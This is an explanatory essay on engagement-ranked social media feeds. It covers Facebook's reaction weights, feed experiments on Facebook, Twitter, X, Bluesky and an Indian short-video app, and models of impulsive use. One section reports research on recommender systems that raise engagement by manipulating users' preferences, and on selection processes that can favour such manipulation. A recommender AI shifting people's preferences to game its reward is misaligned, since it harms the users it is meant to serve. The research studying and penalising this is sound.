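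The theorem concerns an objective that never changes, but companies revise the objectives of real feeds, as X did with its weights between 2023 and 2026. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, with revision, every step can improve overall value if the machine wastes nothing and the person keeps choosing the attributes that currently matter most and changes the objective before things move too far. Holding the omitted attributes constant also works in the model, though a designer would have to know what they are and be able to measure them.

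The machine in a real feed also has far from complete control, since it chooses among existing posts and people can close the app. Attributes may not trade off against each other over a wide range. A video can be both accurate and absorbing, so a better search for candidates could improve both. In the model, the person giving the instructions values every attribute, whereas a company may care about its users' wellbeing only as far as it affects revenue. The NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* recorded a concern about how far the results apply to current systems. The theorems are best read as a reason to expect trouble when a system keeps optimising one measure and nobody checks the others, but they cannot show how far along the table Instagram or TikTok is.

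### When the feed changes its users

A feed can also cause side effects by changing the people and the posts. So far, we have treated both as fixed while the system chose among them.

Suppose Ana finishes 50% of the chess videos she sees, however many she is shown. She starts out finishing only 40% of videos about celebrity feuds, but each one she sees raises that figure by five percentage points, up to a ceiling of 80%. A system that maximises engagement with only the next video will show her chess, and she will finish about 10 videos out of 20. A system that maximises the total over all 20 will show her only feud videos, and she will finish about 14.2 on average. The second system gets more engagement by changing what Ana responds to, although she preferred chess at the start.

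*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj and Jan Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system will improve its performance by changing the people it serves. The usual training method, which reduces the error in predicting a person's next action, gives a model no reward for changing that person. The researchers added an outer process that compared versions of a learner over time and kept those that performed best. In their simulations, this process sometimes selected versions that performed well because they had changed their population. Regularly moving learners between populations reduced the effect, since a learner then no longer benefited from the changes it had caused. A company that tests several ranking models for weeks and keeps the one with the most engagement runs a similar process, which could in principle select for influence over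 users without anyone intending it.

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan, Russell and Hadfield-Menell trained a model on records of past interactions to predict how users' preferences would develop under a recommender not yet deployed. They then penalised recommenders for moving preferences outside a range they defined as safe, such as the changes that would have occurred without the recommender. In their simulations, the penalised systems avoided manipulative behaviour and still obtained engagement.

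Both papers simulate users whose preferences change by rules the researchers wrote, so they show that the incentive can exist, but not how strong it is on a real platform. Reinforcement learning over long periods, the kind of training most likely to create this incentive, remains largely experimental, according to De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*. Some large platforms, such as Kuaishou, already use reinforcement learning, but the rewards Kuaishou describes are based on responses to the recommended videos, and a system can get those rewards without planning to influence users over months.

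Feedback loops can form without such planning. De Pasquale and colleagues explain that when a model predicts poorly for a group of users, they get less relevant recommendations and engage less. The system then has less data about that group, so its predictions for them stay poor.

### When the feed changes what people produce

Creators watch which of their posts do well, and De Pasquale and colleagues describe them as shifting towards formats and topics known to attract engagement, such as emotionally charged or sensational ones. This changes which posts the system has to choose from. In the earlier arithmetic, the top posts were 0.53 standard deviations more harmful than the average post. If creators respond by making more harmful posts, the average rises too, and even someone who switches to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first, will see more harmful posts.

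The best-documented case began in January 2018, when Facebook changed the goal of its News Feed. Mark Zuckerberg said he had told his product teams to focus on helping people have "more meaningful social interactions" instead of on relevant content. Adam Mosseri, who ran the News Feed, said the change would somewhat help news that people shared and talked about, while news they read without discussing would reach fewer people. Zuckerberg said he expected time on Facebook and some measures of engagement to fall. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2026) says internal reports suggest that the company wanted to raise engagement. Both accounts may be partly right, because time on Facebook can fall while comments rise.

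The Wall Street Journal published the weights in 2021 in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*, which drew on leaked internal documents. A like was worth one point. A reaction such as "love" or "angry", or a reshare without added text, was worth five. A significant comment or a reshare with text was worth 30. Points for interactions between people who were not friends were multiplied by between 0.3 and 0.5.

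Newspapers and politicians could seldom gain directly from interactions between friends, but the internal documents that Germano and colleagues quote describe how public pages could still benefit. Facebook predicted whether a viewer would reshare a post and how much activity the reshare would then prompt among the viewer's friends, and it ranked the post higher when it expected more of both. For these pages, whether Ana would share an article with people who would respond mattered much more than whether she would like it.

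Jonah Peretti, BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts and made it hard for other work to reach people, the Journal reported. Facebook's researchers found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had become more negative in response to the change. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and attributed this to the algorithm.

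These reports come from people with reasons to blame Facebook, and there is no comparison group to show what Polish parties would have posted otherwise. But the reports are specific about the mechanism, and Facebook's own researchers, who had little reason to exaggerate, recorded them. By their own account, the parties changed what they posted because they had learned what the system rewarded, which fits the adversarial form of Goodhart's law.

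Facebook later corrected parts of the formula, including the weight on angry reactions, whose history the Washington Post described in *Five Points for Anger, One for a 'Like'* (2021). Company data scientists found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weight in steps and set it to zero in September 2020. According to one internal document, users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and their activity did not change.

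Predicted reshares were more contentious. In spring 2020 Facebook stopped using them to boost civic and health posts. Staff had proposed going further, but Zuckerberg did not want a broader change if it meant a material loss of meaningful social interactions, according to an internal memo reported by the Journal. Facebook had introduced this measure as a proxy for healthy use but was now treating it as a goal in itself.

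Facebook replied that a change in ranking did not cause the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the company existed. That is true, but the accusation in the documents was narrower and concerned what the change had added. Facebook also said that any algorithm may promote some objectionable material, and that it employed a team to find and reduce such effects. Facebook did cut the weight on anger, which is some evidence for this, but the formula had by then been in use for more than two years.

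### Why the most active users matter

Even if publishers had not changed what they wrote, the new weights could have altered what people read. Germano and colleagues modeled this. Each user has an opinion on a question that has a true answer, and each news item reports a position on that question. The users' opinions and the items' positions are both normally distributed around the truth. Users see which side an item is on before they click, most of them prefer their own side, and they click more on items near the top. After reading, some users highlight the item, which stands for a like or a share, but only if its position is close to their own.

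The crucial assumption is that people with extreme opinions highlight more. In the simplest version of the formula, someone at the exact centre is never willing to highlight, someone one standard deviation away is willing 39% of the time, and someone two standard deviations away is willing 86% of the time. The platform then ranks items by popularity, giving each item one point per click and η extra points per highlight.

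Suppose a moderate item and an extreme one get equal numbers of clicks, but 2% of the moderate item's readers highlight it, compared with 10% of the extreme item's. If each click earns one point and each highlight adds η points, the two items score the same when η is 0. When η is 10, they score 1.2 and 2 points per click, and when η is 100, they score 3 and 11. The extreme item moves up the list, and people of every opinion become more likely to click on it. In the simulations, raising η from 0 to 100 increased the average distance between what people read and the truth from 2.4 to 3.6, and the gap between what the two sides read from 1.8 to 2.8. Total engagement also rose, so a platform that wants engagement will choose a high η.

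The result on misinformation follows partly from the model's assumption that the truth lies in the middle, which makes any extreme item false by definition. On many real questions one side is right, and the researchers acknowledge that large asymmetries may change their results. The finding on polarization depends less on this assumption.

The researchers also looked for the predicted effect in surveys from around the time of Facebook's change, comparing changes in the answers of exposed people with changes in those of other people. They report in their 2025 working paper that the share of Italians who placed themselves outside the moderate centre, which averaged 36% before the change, rose by about five percentage points more among those who used the internet to form political opinions than among those who did not. In the United States, the extra rise among Facebook users was between four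 and seven points, depending on the statistical controls, from an average of 19%.

Affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own political side and the other, also rose in Italy. The working paper puts the increase at around 0.9 of a standard deviation, but its table gives 0.067 on a scale with a standard deviation of 0.57, which is only about 0.12 of a standard deviation. The Italian survey did not record who used Facebook, and Italy held a general election in March 2018. The results hold when the researchers leave out the months before the vote, which makes the election a less likely explanation, but anything else that affected internet users differently that spring could have contributed.

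*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues, 2026) tests the mechanism more directly. The team, which includes Germano and Gómez, first gave 432 Americans randomly ordered lists of ten articles about the same event from outlets across the political spectrum. After clicking on an article, about half of the participants with extreme views said they would like or share it, compared with 30% to 40% of the others. The model's assumption about extreme users therefore held, but in a milder form.

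The team then let rankings develop from the choices of 1,534 further participants. One version counted only clicks and showed everyone the same list. Centrist articles rose close to the top of it, with an average position of 2.4 out of 10. The other version gave each highlight 100 extra points and based each participant's list entirely on the choices of people on the same side. In that version, left-leaning and right-leaning participants clicked about 20% more on extreme articles from their own side and 15% to 20% less on centrist ones.

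The second version combined two changes, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. The team's simulations suggest that personalization mattered more than the reward for highlights. The weight of 100 is also well above Facebook's 30 for a long comment, and each combination of topic and ranking had only three runs. The experiment measured clicks, not changes in opinion, which field experiments on real feeds address more directly.

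### Does engagement track what people value?

People often click on, finish and share things because they find them worthwhile, so a feed that maximises engagement often gives them what they want. If the correlation between engagement and value to the user is 0.5, the top 1% of posts by engagement average 1.33 standard deviations above the mean in value. A feed that ignored engagement would lose this benefit. The same posts may also average 0.53 standard deviations above the mean in harmfulness, so a user can be right to prefer the feed even though it shows more harmful posts than it would if its objective counted harm.

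In one case of the Germano model, giving engagement more weight improves what people learn. If people with moderate and extreme opinions are equally willing to highlight items, most highlights come from the many people near the truth, so a higher weight moves accurate items up the list. The researchers suggest that this case describes reviews of services, film recommendations and health information that has not become political, such as the local infection rates and symptoms that people shared in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic. The case also complicates their main policy proposal, a tax that platforms would pay on each highlight. A uniform tax would discourage platforms from giving engagement more weight even where that helps, and the researchers suggest that a more refined tax could target political or health content.

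The defence works best when users can judge an item for themselves and bear the consequences of their choice. Someone who follows a bread recipe finds out the same day whether it works, and will skip the author's next video if it doesn't. Ana cannot tell from her feed that the council never planned to ban bicycles, so her reply to that post is not evidence of its accuracy. If she shares it, the harm falls on other people, including councillors who receive abuse over a plan they never made, and none of them took part in the interaction that the system recorded. The defence also assumes that people who engage resemble those who only read, which is least likely in politics. Even when these conditions hold, people sometimes act against their own considered preferences.

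## Does ranking by predicted engagement spread false and hostile posts?

Since 2020, several research teams have used real feeds to test whether ranking by engagement shows people more false or hostile posts. Their findings seem to conflict, partly because the teams measured different things.

Exposure is how much of some kind of content a person sees. Amplification is how much more of it they see than they would under a stated baseline. An effect is a change in the person, such as a new belief about an election or a colder feeling towards the other party. Suppose 6 of the first 100 posts in Ana's feed are hostile, and a chronological feed would have shown her 4. Her exposure is 6%, and the ranking amplifies hostile posts by half compared with the chronological feed. If 100 posts drawn at random from the whole platform would have included 8 hostile ones, the same ranking reduces hostile posts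 by a quarter compared with the random sample. None of these figures measures the effect on Ana, such as whether she has become more hostile.

### What people share

The best-known evidence that false stories spread farther and faster online than true ones is *The spread of true and false news online* (2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral, who followed both kinds through chains of retweets on Twitter. They measured what people chose to share and did not test how a ranking system would handle the same stories.

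If people are more likely to reshare false stories than true ones, a ranking that rewards predicted reshares could spread false stories further. But the ranking also counts other predicted actions, and a platform may lower the scores of sources that fact-checkers have caught publishing false stories. Measuring the net effect requires an experiment on a working feed.

### False posts on Facebook and Instagram

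Meta allowed such an experiment during the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave a random group of consenting users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December and left the others on the default ranking. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part, according to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA, 2023).

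Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that Facebook's chronological feed raised the share of content from untrustworthy sources by more than two-thirds and cut uncivil content by almost half. Facebook's ranking therefore showed people less content from untrustworthy sources than the chronological feed would have, but nearly twice as much uncivil content.

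People also used the platforms less without the ranking. NYU Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* compares both groups with the average American user. Participants on the default ranking spent 73% more time than that average, and those on the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed reduced participants' time by about a fifth. Iyer gives the fall as 73%, apparently confusing the comparison between the two groups with the comparison to the average user.

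The study measured falsehood indirectly, counting a post as untrustworthy if the account behind it had two or more reports against it, whatever the post itself contained. This measure included harmless posts from those accounts and missed false posts from accounts with fewer reports. The study's baseline was a newest-first feed, which gives the most room to whoever posts most often and so may favor pages that publish many dubious stories. Facebook's ranking could therefore look good by comparison without doing anything to identify falsehood.

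### The dispute over Meta's emergency measures

Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) objected in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta had changed the comparison feed during the experiment. Around the election, Meta introduced 63 temporary "break glass" measures, many meant to slow false claims of voter fraud, and the 2023 paper did not report these measures. Using a separate Meta dataset of news links, the critics found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views was about 24% lower between 3 November 2020 and 8 March 2021.

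The public knows little about what the measures did. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) draws on a leaked congressional memo, which Jackson helped write and which describes 12 of the 63 measures. Under one of them, Facebook reduced the reach of users who had repeatedly posted content that fact-checkers rated false. That content is close to the category that Guess and colleagues counted as untrustworthy. Facebook withdrew the measure in December 2020 and brought it back for a time in January, so for part of the experiment the ordinary feed was probably limiting the spread of the posts the researchers were counting.

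A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower under Facebook's ranking than under the chronological feed. Suppose the emergency measures lowered the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the study and did not affect the chronological feed. If we set the chronological feed's share at 100, the ranked feed's share was 59.1, and without the measures it would have been 59.1 / 0.76, or about 78. The untrustworthy share would still have been lower under Facebook's ranking, but by about 22% instead of 41%.

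The measures would have had to cut the ranked share by about 41% to erase the difference. Bagchi and colleagues estimate a cut of 24%, but that estimate is too uncertain to rule out 41%. They looked only at links to news outlets, and their study period only partly overlaps with the experiment's. They add that a surge in election misinformation could have masked a larger drop.

Jackson reports that the original researchers stand by their process and results, and point out that they had described their findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They warned in their paper that a different ranking system might have produced different results. That is a fair caution about applying the findings elsewhere, but readers could not have learned from it that the ranking changed during the study. The later *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer* objects that none of the original publications explicitly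 mentioned the measures, and that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes academic work harder to replicate.

The evidence supports only a narrow finding, that in late 2020 Facebook's whole system, including its emergency measures, showed users less content from known offenders than a newest-first feed did. This is little evidence of what ranking by predicted engagement would do without such restraints.

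### Hostile posts on Twitter and Bluesky

Researchers working without the companies' help have found parallels on other platforms to the rise in incivility under Facebook's ranking. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. For each user, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users read both sets in random order and judged whether each tweet's author was angry and whether each political tweet attacked the other side. They also said how each tweet made them feel.

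Of the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected, 62% expressed anger and 46% contained hostility towards political opponents, compared with 52% and 38% in the chronological set. The ranking therefore amplified both by about a fifth. After reading its selections, users felt worse about their opponents by 0.17 of a standard deviation and better about their own side by 0.08. GPT-4, a language model, also labelled the tweets, with similar results, which makes it less likely that the difference came from oversensitive readers.

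The ranking showed users a larger share of political tweets from their opponents rather than isolating them with their own side. Opponents' tweets made up 16% of the political tweets it selected, compared with 11% in the chronological set, while the share from the user's own side rose only from 48% to 50%.

For each tweet, the team also asked users whether they wanted to see others like it. Users rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall, but the political ones lower. So, in an exploratory analysis, the researchers took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and kept the ten that person most wanted. The new lists were less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's.

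Nearly all of that improvement came from leaving out tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents stayed about as common as before. A feed that follows what people say they want could therefore be calmer but also more of an echo chamber. The researchers could avoid this by choosing the tweet without hostility whenever two tied, which satisfied users just as well. But nobody used either version as a live feed. The researchers also had few tweets to choose from, half of them picked by Twitter's ranking, so there may have been few civil posts from the other side to include.

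Twitter's ranking used many rules besides predicted engagement, so we can't tell from Milli's comparison which of them favoured anger. A team led by William Brady got closer to an answer on Bluesky, a social network whose open design lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes how the team randomly assigned 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One feed ranked posts by predicted engagement and another showed the newest first. The third ranked posts lower if they were likely to be toxic or came from the most prolific posters, and higher if they were likely to start constructive dialogue.

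Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement feed showed about 37% more moral outrage and political content before the election, and nearly 80% more after it. Its users came to see their network as more hostile to the other party and underestimated how inappropriate other people found toxic posts. Their posting, liking and sharing did not change significantly. The third feed showed less toxic content than the engagement feed, and after the election its users enjoyed Bluesky more.

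These figures come from the university's own announcement, and Bluesky's users lean left. The engagement feed was also only an imitation of commercial ones. Meta and X train on far more behaviour than an academic team can collect, so their models might pick out provocative posts more accurately, or find more posts that hold people's attention without provoking them. Still, this is the most direct evidence that ranking by predicted engagement can increase outrage in a feed, because the researchers knew what their system was maximising.

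### Toxic posts in India

In *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, Kalra (2024) used a much larger sample and a different baseline. A TikTok-like platform in India with nearly 200 million users replaced its ranking with random selection for about a million of them and kept four million others on the ordinary feed for comparison. Kalra counted political posts that attacked India's Muslim minority and that an automated Google classifier scored as toxic, whether or not they made false claims. Users had accepted the platform's terms of service but had not volunteered for a study, so the sample was not limited to people willing to let researchers watch them.

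In the first month, users with random feeds viewed 27% fewer toxic posts and shared 20% fewer. They also spent 35% less time on the platform.

A random feed shows toxic posts about as often as they occur in the pool, so it provides the baseline assumed in the earlier arithmetic of selection. The 27% drop in toxic posts viewed overstates the difference from that baseline, because users with random feeds also viewed fewer posts of all kinds. Users on the ordinary feed viewed 247 posts in the month, and users with random feeds viewed 35 fewer, a drop of 14%. As a share of everything viewed, toxic posts therefore fell by about 15%. By this rough calculation, the platform's ranking made the share of toxic posts in feeds about 18% higher than random selection would have.

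The effect differed widely between users. Random selection gives everyone the same chance of seeing a toxic post, so exposure fell most for those whose feeds had contained the most toxic posts. Some of these users left the platform, and in a later survey they reported spending more time on other platforms. Users with random feeds also shared the toxic posts they saw at an 18% higher rate, and relied on search to find what the feed no longer showed them. Using a model of this behaviour, Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure to toxic posts reduces sharing of them by only 0.16%.

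Only 0.5% of the platform's users had random feeds, so creators had no reason to change what they posted. If the platform had changed everyone's feed, creators of hateful videos would have lost part of their audience, and some might have turned to other subjects. The experiment could not detect this change in what creators post. Milli and colleagues note the same limitation in the Meta experiment, and it also applies to the Twitter and Bluesky studies.

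### Does a different feed change what people think?

Guess and colleagues found no significant change in political knowledge, positions on political issues, or affective polarization after three months on the chronological feed. Companion experiments also found no measurable effect on polarization. One removed reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds, and another cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third, according to Iyer. In India, Kalra surveyed about 8,000 users and found that those with random feeds held the same political attitudes as other users.

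*Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues, 2026) reports another experiment from around the 2020 election. The researchers showed people about 70% less content in their feeds from sources that repeatedly posted misinformation. They detected no change in attitudes or beliefs, even among people who had seen the most of this content beforehand.

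Marian-Andrei Rizoiu, a misinformation researcher at the University of Technology Sydney, gives further figures from this study in the university's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026). Repeat offenders supplied 1.1% of what the median American user saw on Facebook and 0.1% on Instagram. But 23% of Facebook users received nearly 80% of this content, so the average person in that group saw about 13 times as much of it as the average person outside it. For the most exposed 2.5%, it made up roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from pages and groups.

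These figures support part of the argument in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) that people exaggerate how much false content the average user sees and how far algorithms are to blame for it. But the low average depends on what fact-checkers catch. Rizoiu cites an estimate that unflagged misleading posts about Covid-19 vaccines had 46 times the total impact of those fact-checkers had flagged.

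He also considers the experiment's change to people's feeds too small to settle the question. For three months, it removed about three of the 250 posts a participant saw on Facebook each day, while Meta's emergency measures were already reducing falsehoods for everyone. People's political views form over years of family life, television and argument, so removing three posts a day might not change those views even if such posts had helped to form them.

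The survey questions may also matter. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies* describes an internal Facebook study in which large changes to the ranking had no effect on how people rated their wellbeing, and recommends asking about specific experiences with content instead. This could explain why Milli and colleagues, who asked about opponents immediately after each tweet, found a shift that Guess and colleagues did not find when they asked about people's general feelings. The two results are compatible, because irritation that passes by the next morning would appear only in surveys taken right after each tweet.

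### Switching the ranking on

In most of these experiments, people who were used to a ranked feed lost it or saw a cleaned-up version. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested switching the ranking on as well as off. X let users choose between a chronological feed and a ranked one, and in the summer of 2023 the researchers paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed. After seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey. About a quarter of them had been using the chronological feed before the study, so the results for switching the ranking on come from 1,206 people.

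| Outcome | Chronological users who stayed | Chronological users who switched to the ranking | Ranked-feed users who stayed | Ranked-feed users who switched to chronological |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement with Republican policy priorities | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
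| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Switching the ranking on moved people's views in a conservative direction. The shift was 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21) on an index of all the questions about policy and current events, which would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. Most of the shift came from Republicans and independents, and Democrats' views hardly changed. Switching the ranking off had no significant effect on any of the political attitudes. Neither change affected party loyalty or affective polarization.

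A browser extension recorded the first 100 posts that some participants would see in the chronological and ranked feeds. Conservative posts made up 14.6% of the chronological feeds and 17.1% of the ranked ones, while the liberal share rose only from 32.0% to 33.0%. Political activists' share of posts was also larger in the ranked feeds, and news organisations' share fell from 26.7% to 11.3%. Posts in the ranked feeds had nearly five times as many likes on average, partly because the newest posts, which appear first in the chronological feeds, have had less time to collect them.

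Gauthier and colleagues think the effect persists because the ranking changes whom people follow. Participants who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. In chronological order, their feeds would contain about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. A user who turns the ranking off still follows those activists. Long-term users of the ranked feed may have followed such accounts years ago. The table is consistent with this, since after seven weeks people who had switched the ranking on gave much the same answers as people who had been using it all along.

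Another possible explanation is that people who had deliberately chosen the chronological feed respond differently to a ranked one. They were slightly older and more educated than the others, and used X more for news. The difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off remained when the researchers adjusted for such characteristics, but they could not adjust for traits they had not measured, such as a desire for control.

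The findings from X change how we should read the Meta experiment, in which Guess and colleagues switched the ranking off for people who already had it. Doing the same on X also had no effect. The Meta result is consistent with Facebook's ranking never having influenced anyone's politics, but it is also what we would expect if that influence persisted through the pages and groups the ranking had already led people to follow. Gauthier and colleagues show that this kind of persistence happened on X. Nobody has shown that it happened on Facebook, where many connections are friends and relatives whom people did not find through the ranking.

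Some experiments have found political effects when people leave a platform, which removes the accounts they follow as well as the ranking. Gauthier and colleagues cite a study in which deactivating Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. In another, deactivation before the 2020 election reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the result missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance.

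The X result also does not show that predicted engagement caused the conservative tilt, because the experiment took place after Elon Musk bought the company and the effects may depend on the owner's preferences. But Gauthier and colleagues cite an earlier study which found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content when the company introduced it in 2016, under different owners.

### Why the results differ

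The experiments compared different rankings with different baselines.

| Platform | Ranking tested | Baseline | What the ranking showed more or less of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, late 2020 | Meta's own, with emergency measures | Newest first | Less political and untrustworthy content, more incivility |
| Twitter, February 2023 | Twitter's own | Newest first, followed accounts only | More anger and hostility to opponents |
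| X, summer 2023 | X's own | Newest first, followed accounts only | More politics and activists, fewer news outlets |
| TikTok-like app in India | The platform's own | Random posts | More toxic posts about Muslims |
| Bluesky, late 2024 | Built by researchers | Newest first | More politics and moral outrage |

The findings conflict most clearly on political content. Facebook's ranking showed people less of it than the chronological feed did, while the rankings on X and Bluesky showed them more. Company policy may explain part of the difference, since Facebook had stopped using predicted reshares to boost civic posts in spring 2020, a few months before the experiment. Users' reasons for being on each platform may explain some of it too. People go to X to follow and argue about politics, so political posts attract a lot of engagement there, whereas on Facebook they compete with personal news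 from friends and family.

Facebook and Twitter also differed in which side's posts gained more from ranking. Both ranked feeds showed people more posts from their own side and from the other side than a newest-first feed would have. On Facebook, like-minded sources gained 5.6 percentage points and opposing ones 2. On Twitter, the user's own side gained 2 points and opponents 5. Unlike a newest-first feed of followed accounts, Twitter's ranked feed included posts from strangers, which may be why it showed more posts from opponents.

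The results on hostility mostly agree. Rankings on Facebook, on Twitter, in India and on Bluesky all showed people more uncivil, angry or toxic content than the baseline did, although each team defined such content differently. The increases ranged from about a fifth to a near doubling. None of the experiments that measured affective polarization found that switching the ranking on or off changed it, but a separate team did change it by reordering hostile political posts on X.

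The evidence on falsehood is much thinner, because the Twitter, X, Bluesky and Indian studies did not measure whether posts were true. It comes almost entirely from Facebook and Instagram in 2020, and both have changed since. Munger notes in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in summer 2021, after the experiment had ended. In April 2025 Meta also stopped using outside fact-checkers in the United States. Their verdicts had identified the repeat offenders. UTS reports a warning from Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues that exposure to falsehoods there "could increase considerably".

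## Do people want what the ranking gives them?

Engineers who treat clicks and viewing time as signs of what people want assume that people choose what they prefer, so their choices show their preferences. Economists call this revealed preference. The assumption is often true. Ana opens a video about mending a bicycle because her bicycle is broken. But the platform also logs a view when she watches a video because it started playing by itself, or because she is putting off going to bed.

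Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, but the guest was hoping that someone would take the bowl away. Similarly, a platform that cared only about its users' happiness could harm them if it had only their behaviour to go by.

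### Impulse and reflection

The paper turns this idea into a model of a person with two sides. The impulsive side reacts to the item on the screen. The reflective side thinks ahead, and the model treats its judgement as what the person really wants. Four quantities describe a visit to the platform:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
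- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective side still wants more.
- p is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive side, in which case the person moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The researchers call this "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective side is interested. This phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item is worth v − W. Then the reflective side has had enough, but the person keeps going for as long as each item appeals to the impulsive side. This second phase lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Over the whole visit,

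items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the person = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the value would be negative, the person stays away and both figures are zero. The table compares four feeds, with W = 1 and v = 1.5.

| Feed | q | p | Items viewed | Value to the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.90 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Holds interest for longer | 0.929 | 0 | 14 | 7 |
| More moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
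| More moreish still | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that tested the second and third feeds against the original would find that each raised viewing by 40%. The second feed also raises the value of a visit by 40%, while the third cuts it by 80%. The company could not distinguish the two feeds by session length alone. If it keeps making the feed more moreish, viewing rises to 15 items, by which point the visit is worth nothing, and then the person suddenly quits.

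Some moreishness can be good for people, because gripping videos are often better videos. Suppose the value of an item rises with moreishness, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. The value of a visit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6, when p is 0.5 and people view 11 items. Viewing peaks at nearly 19 items, when p is about 0.9 and the visit is again worth nothing. A company that raised p from zero would help its users at first, but to give them the most value it would have to stop at 0.5, while viewing, its measure of success, was still rising.

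The model doesn't specify how large p is on any real platform. It also assumes that the reflective side is right. This is debatable, because someone can plan an evening of chess lessons and be glad afterwards to have watched something silly instead. Finally, the model assumes that before people open the app, they correctly estimate what the visit will be worth.

### How much use people would rather avoid

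A person who enjoys every minute of scrolling has no reason to pay for software that stops it. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes a 2020 experiment that used this reasoning to measure self-control problems. About 2,000 American adults, recruited through Facebook adverts, installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

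The researchers let a randomly chosen group set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Participants weren't paid to set limits, but 89% did, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for three more weeks.

A second treatment tested for habit. For three weeks, the researchers paid some participants $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use, and use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments stopped, they were still using the apps for 12 minutes a day less than the control group, apparently because cutting back had made it easier to keep their use down.

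Allcott and colleagues fitted an economic model to these results and estimated that people would use social media 31% less, or 48 fewer minutes a day, if they had no self-control problems. The limits cut use by about half that percentage, so the estimate depends partly on the model. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. When asked about their phones in general, about 42% did not want to change how much they used them, and about 40% wanted to cut down by more than a fifth.

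The participants were volunteers, and the surveys guided them through setting limits, which probably made the limits more effective than they would be if users had to find the feature in a settings menu. But the estimate rose when the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the American population, and the experiment took place before short videos had spread across most platforms.

People may overuse apps and still be better off with them. Allcott and colleagues put the cost of self-control problems at about $20 billion a year in the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform gives its American users between $50 billion and more than $300 billion of value a year. But those estimates assume that everyone else is on the platform too. Allcott and colleagues also cite research in which users valued social media positively, but the total turned negative once the researchers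 counted its costs to people who did not use it. Someone may open an app every day mainly to avoid missing what their friends are talking about.

Participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps in future. People who underestimate how long they will stay may keep coming back even after a visit is worth less than nothing to them, which is the point at which people quit in the model of the two sides. The company would then not see the sudden departures that could warn it.

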